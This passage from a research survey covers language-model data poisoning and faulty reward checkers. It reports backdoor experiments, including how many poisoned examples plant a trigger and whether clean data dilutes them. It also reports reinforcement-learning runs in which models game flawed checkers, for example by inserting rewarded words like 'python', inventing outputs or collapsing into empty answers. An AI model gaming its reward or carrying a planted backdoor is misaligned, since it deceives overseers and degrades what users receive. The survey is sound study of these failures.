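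The number of poisoned examples still mattered. With a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the persona appeared in 77% of answers to "Michael" when 600 examples were poisoned, but in only 8% when 100 were, with the same total number of examples and training steps. The amount of clean data can also matter, depending on its type. Adding clean examples of the same task strengthened the effect, while adding unrelated instructions weakened it somewhat.

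*SilentCall* (2026) reports a replication using a hidden tool-use behaviour in a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. Across 161 runs, whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, though near the threshold the random seed could decide the outcome. With at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models showed the behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. However, the clean dataset varied only about fourfold in size, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, which covered a hundredfold range.

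### Does the count hold for larger models?

Anthropic, which took part in the original study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that producing gibberish is a much simpler goal than stealing data, and that the largest model in the study was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

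No published experiment appears to have tested whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant in pre-training above 13 billion parameters. GPT-3.5-turbo may be larger, but its size is not public and the researchers only fine-tuned it. Large models can train on 15 trillion tokens, about 58 times as many as the study's largest run. Applying the result at that scale means extrapolating over a wider range than the study covered, since its largest training set was 43 times the size of its smallest.

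Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more complex backdoor can survive later training on clean data and leave ordinary behaviour unchanged. However, they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number and share of poisoned documents changed together.

### Random noise in pre-training text

Web text also contains gibberish that nobody planted, such as the output of decoding errors. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on web text mixed with sequences of random tokens. They measured the loss on clean text, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The loss rose by only 0.2% with 5% random tokens and by about 1% with 20%. Part of this increase arose because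 the noisy runs included less clean text.

The noise did little harm in this experiment, where the gibberish came in separate sequences. Ru and colleagues' explanation assumes that clean text never contains anything resembling those sequences, so the model can learn to predict noise after noise without changing its predictions for ordinary text. The errors did not cancel as zero-mean errors would. If random tokens regularly followed ordinary sentences, they would pull the model's predictions towards giving every token the same probability, and more data would not remove that bias. The same separation helps preserve a backdoor, because clean text without the trigger does not correct the model's response to it.

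Noise can also damage a model in ways that average loss does not measure. When Ru and colleagues drew the noise from a narrower range of tokens, the model's loss on clean text was lower than with the original noise. But simple classifiers that used its internal features were about 1.4 percentage points less accurate, averaged over four tasks, than classifiers that used the features of a model trained on clean text.

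Noise can also make training fail. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds for each setting. They counted a run as divergent if its loss rose well above its previous best and stayed there. None of the runs on clean data diverged. Divergence was more likely when the noise came from only a few distinct tokens, when there was more of it, and when the model had more layers. A 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs with 5% noise.

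Ru and colleagues saw no such failures, but they tested one small model, mostly with noise drawn from nearly the whole vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues repeated each setting 20 times, so they could estimate how often training fails, which is impossible from a single run. The failures come from unstable training, which the formulas for averages do not cover. An extra normalisation step inside the network prevented all of them in a model with 540 million parameters, even at 70% noise. Cleaning the data still gave the best results, because even the models that trained stably predicted clean text less well as the noise increased.

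### How damage grows with the poison rate

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupting a share ε of the training text affects performance on ordinary text. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same architecture, amount of text and training schedule. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

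C × ε^a

where the exponent a is not a whole number, and both C and a change with the size of the model and the length of training.

Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. Take a model with one parameter θ, whose best value on clean text is θ₀, and let H be the curvature of the clean loss there. If the poisoned text has a loss with slope g at θ₀, a small share ε of it acts like a constant gradient bias b = εg on a quadratic loss with μ = H. The offset −b/μ and the excess loss b²/(2μ) then become

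θ − θ₀ = −εg/H and excess loss = ε²g²/(2H)

The shift is proportional to ε and the damage to ε², regardless of the number of tokens. Halving the poison rate should therefore cut the damage to a quarter. Because the measured exponents are not whole numbers, at least one assumption behind this calculation must fail in real training. Halder and colleagues suggest that the loss has many nearly flat directions, in which H is tiny and a little poison eventually causes a large shift. Training moves the parameters slowly in those directions and stops before they settle, so the damage depends on how long training runs. They show that this could produce a fractional exponent, but call the link to real language models a modelling hypothesis.

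These experiments used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, and the power law may not hold at very small ε. The experiments also would not detect a backdoor like the one in Souly and colleagues' models, because ordinary test text almost never contains the trigger. Testing triggered prompts doesn't measure how much a larger share of poison would damage the model's general performance.

Halder and colleagues also solve a simplified regression model exactly. In this model, the effect of poison depends on how many clean examples each feature has, so clean data dilutes the poison only when it covers the same features. When clean examples are scarce, one poisoned example can dominate the feature it touches. As a rough illustration, with ε = 1%, about one feature in a hundred might be wrong by 1 and the rest unaffected, for a mean squared error of 0.01. If every feature instead has many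 clean and poisoned examples, each is wrong by about 0.01, and the mean squared error is 0.0001.

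## What happens when the reward signal itself is wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own training examples, and the outside information it receives is a score for each one. If some scores are wrong, the damage depends mainly on whether the model can learn to produce the incorrectly scored answers.

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. One training step works as follows:

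1. Give the model a question and sample several answers.
2. Run an automatic checker on each answer, for instance a comparison with an answer key. The reward is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result is that answer's advantage.
4. Adjust the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

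If one answer in four passes, its advantage is 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. If all four pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. It reports that on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language model used as the checker had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%.

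### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Write FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates. A correct answer then earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

If a share p of the answers is correct, the average reward in a large group is FPR + Jp. Subtracting it gives

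average advantage of a correct answer = J(1 − p)

average advantage of a wrong answer = −Jp

With a perfect checker, these would be 1 − p and −p. The errors are not zero-mean, because a wrong answer receives an average reward of FPR instead of 0, but subtracting the group average removes that constant. This leaves the true advantage multiplied by J, plus zero-mean noise. When both error rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η, the same factor as for random label flips in classification. For the two MATH-500 checkers, J is about 0.90 and 0.50.

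*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives how p changes during training. If J is above zero, p approaches 1. A smaller positive J only slows this down. For example, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, training takes twice as many steps at J = 0.5 as at J = 1. If J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness and p drifts at random. If J is below zero, wrong answers earn more reward on average than correct ones, and training drives p towards 0. The analysis assumes small steps and a model that already answers correctly some of the time.

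To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python programming problems and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The table shows the share it solved after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
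| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts it should. The experiment was too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one. The fall at J = −0.1 is surprisingly steep for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer answers, which the software cuts off and scores as 0, pushing J down further.

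At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The model solves few problems at first, so a checker that accepts 70% of wrong answers makes many more mistakes than one that rejects 70% of correct ones. These mistakes increase the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. For a question that the model answers correctly 12.8% of the time, J divided by the standard deviation is 0.68 with the false positives, 1.56 with the false negatives, and 2.99 with a perfect checker.

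### Why studies of random errors disagree

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for a random share of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% were flipped, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. J was only 0.2, so the result fits the theory if the run was long enough to make up for much slower learning. At 50% flips, where J is zero, the model didn't learn. But the formula for J doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning.

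El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found that randomly flipping rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. When the checker had a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 40%, Llama-3.2-3B scored 52.6% on competition mathematics, almost the same as its 52.8% with a perfect checker. Under the same noise, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9%.

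Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs had a fixed length and included a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. A fixed length turns a delay into a loss. The penalty can make the loss permanent, because training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty, much as a constant gradient bias holds a parameter away from its best value. Without the division by the standard deviation, this balance is at

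odds of a correct answer = (original odds) × e^(J/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take a model that starts at 20% accuracy. With β = 0.5, it settles at 65% if the checker is perfect but at 40% if J is 0.5, however long it trains. With β = 0.05, it exceeds 99.9% in both cases. Random errors therefore cause a substantial permanent loss only when the penalty is strong compared with J.

El Mansouri and colleagues correct the rewards by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by J. The group average already removes the false-positive term, so the correction only multiplies the reward's contribution by 1/J, which makes the penalty relatively weaker. The correction raised Qwen3-4B from 24.9% to 31.6%, well short of the clean result. On a set of easier problems, it lifted Llama-3.2-1B to 71.0% under light noise, above the 65.7% the same model reached with a perfect checker. El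 Mansouri and colleagues think the correction may also act as regularization. Another possibility is that the original settings weren't the best ones even for clean rewards.

How the errors are distributed within groups also matters. In a programming study by Plesner and colleagues, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of the groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, according to Gupta and Joshi, but flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. This is probably because when every answer in a group is wrong, flipping all the rewards still leaves them equal, so no answer gets an advantage. Flipping just one of eight rewards in such a group gives that answer an advantage of about 2.6 after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Such errors cancel over many questions, but they add a lot of noise.

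Benchmark results can also be misleading when a model has already seen the problems. Random rewards, for which J = 0, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The experiments in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggest that the model had seen the problems before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random or incorrect rewards produced at most small and unstable gains. Gupta and Joshi consider the explanation unsettled because some researchers instead attribute the gains to details of the training algorithm.

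Other disagreements arise because studies test different kinds of error. Zhu and Kang replaced correct entries in the answer key with the model's own wrong answers, which rewarded the model for repeating its mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the entries were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors depend on what the model writes, so they are not random.

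### One arithmetic task, eleven checkers

A systematic error depends on a property of the question or answer, so it recurs whenever that property does. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors on one task, adding and subtracting several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A perfect checker is easy to write for this task, so they could add errors deliberately and still measure true accuracy.

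They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each question. They then tested each model on 500 further questions, with 16 answers to each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
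| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers that contain a displayed equation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects answers that don't contain one | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9 | 50.8 |
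| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The Qwen model finished within 3.4 points of the clean result in all six cases. OLMo had not caught up by step 500, and its gap was larger, reaching 13.5 points when the checker randomly rejected half the correct answers.

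Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the advantages shrank to nearly zero and learning plateaued. The plateaus are also less impressive than the first row suggests, because the untrained Qwen model already scores 53.3% when its answers are sampled with less randomness.

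Rewarding "Certainly" taught the models to open with that word and then do the arithmetic, mostly correctly. Rewarding "python" taught them to write Python-like code that was never run and then invent its output. For the example above, one such answer gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The models had learned a whole style of answering along with the rewarded word, and the "python" style ruined their accuracy.

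Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern with two other training algorithms, across three random seeds, and in a model with 32 billion parameters. All of these experiments used the same arithmetic task and errors that the researchers had introduced deliberately.

### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

Suppose that out of 100 answers, 20 are correct, 10 are wrong but contain a trigger (the property that makes the checker accept them), and 70 are wrong and lack the trigger. The average reward is 0.30. The correct answers and the wrong answers with the trigger each have an advantage of 0.70, so training makes both more common.

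Suppose instead that the checker accepts 10 of the 80 wrong answers at random. The false-positive rate is still 12.5% and the average reward is still 0.30. But a wrong answer now receives an average reward of 0.125, so its average advantage is −0.175. This is the same for every type of wrong answer, so training makes them all rarer.

What happens with a trigger depends partly on how often it appears before training and partly on its conditional advantage. Egashira and colleagues calculate the conditional advantage by averaging the advantages that a perfect checker would have given to all the answers containing the trigger. It is positive if these answers tend to be better than the other answers to the same questions, and negative if they tend to be worse.

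They tested both factors on OLMo with dozens of three-word phrases, each appearing in 5% to 15% of the model's original answers. They trained a separate model for each phrase, using a checker that accepted any answer containing that phrase. The table shows four examples.

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
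| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases normally appear in sound reasoning, so they spread along with correct answers until the checker accepted nearly everything and learning stalled. "Let me verify" appeared with worse answers and was fairly rare. Correct answers without it spread first, and the phrase died out. "Reason step by" appeared with equally bad answers but was twice as common. It comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model ended up repeating them instead of answering.

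The initial false-positive rate for "reason step by" was at most about 15%, which puts J at 0.85 or more. The same model reached 87.4% with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, where J was 0.5. A checker that rejected everything written in English started with a false-negative rate near 100%, and so a J close to zero, but it only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its output.

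Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of approximate answers that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the true value or only those below it. This lowered the initial error rate but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the checker now rewarded errors in only one direction.

The same rule can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. Rewarding the word "python" had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct because that model never wrote it during training.

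### Training selects the errors that pay

Training makes any answer that earns an above-average reward more common, whether or not the reward is correct. If a certain kind of wrong answer reliably passes the checker, the model produces more of it, and the checker's error rate rises. The errors end up biased in the same direction, so the result resembles adversarial bias even though these experiments involve no outside attacker.

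A faulty reward is worse than a fixed fraction of corrupted data, because the corrupted share can grow from a few per cent to nearly all of the data as the model trains. Sampling more answers to each question doesn't help, because it only measures the faulty reward more precisely.

Checkers with natural flaws can fail in the same way. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, the checker was a language model that tended to accept answers that opened like a typical piece of reasoning. After training, 94% of the outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that training against a model that scores the individual steps of a solution led to a similar collapse into empty or nearly empty answers, which the scoring model rated highly.

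The comparison with an adversary has limits, because an adversary chooses errors for the damage they do, whereas training reinforces errors only because they earn reward. Of the two words, an adversary would pick "python" over "Certainly" because it does more damage, but training reinforces either word if the model already uses it often enough.

Many systematic errors therefore do little harm. The model can usually learn to avoid false negatives, unless the checker rejects every answer in some subject area and so leaves nothing to learn from. Some false positives are hard to exploit. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded answers whose length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and learning was only delayed. Gupta and Joshi describe programming tests that accepted some faulty programs. This inflated the training reward, but the share of such errors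 didn't grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

Training may also stop favoring a trigger that works only some of the time. If "python" earns a reward half the time, a wrong answer containing it earns 0.5 on average. That is above the group's average only until the other answers earn more than 0.5, after which training discourages the word. When Egashira and colleagues tested this case, the models did not exploit the trigger and learned almost normally. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, the Qwen model began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps.

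Occasional use of a perfect checker can help, much as a small verified sample corrected the average of a large database. When every tenth step used one, the plateaus became delays. This did not prevent the collapse caused by "python"; preventing that required a perfect checker in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker accepted all of these answers, so nearly all the learning came from the perfect checker's steps.
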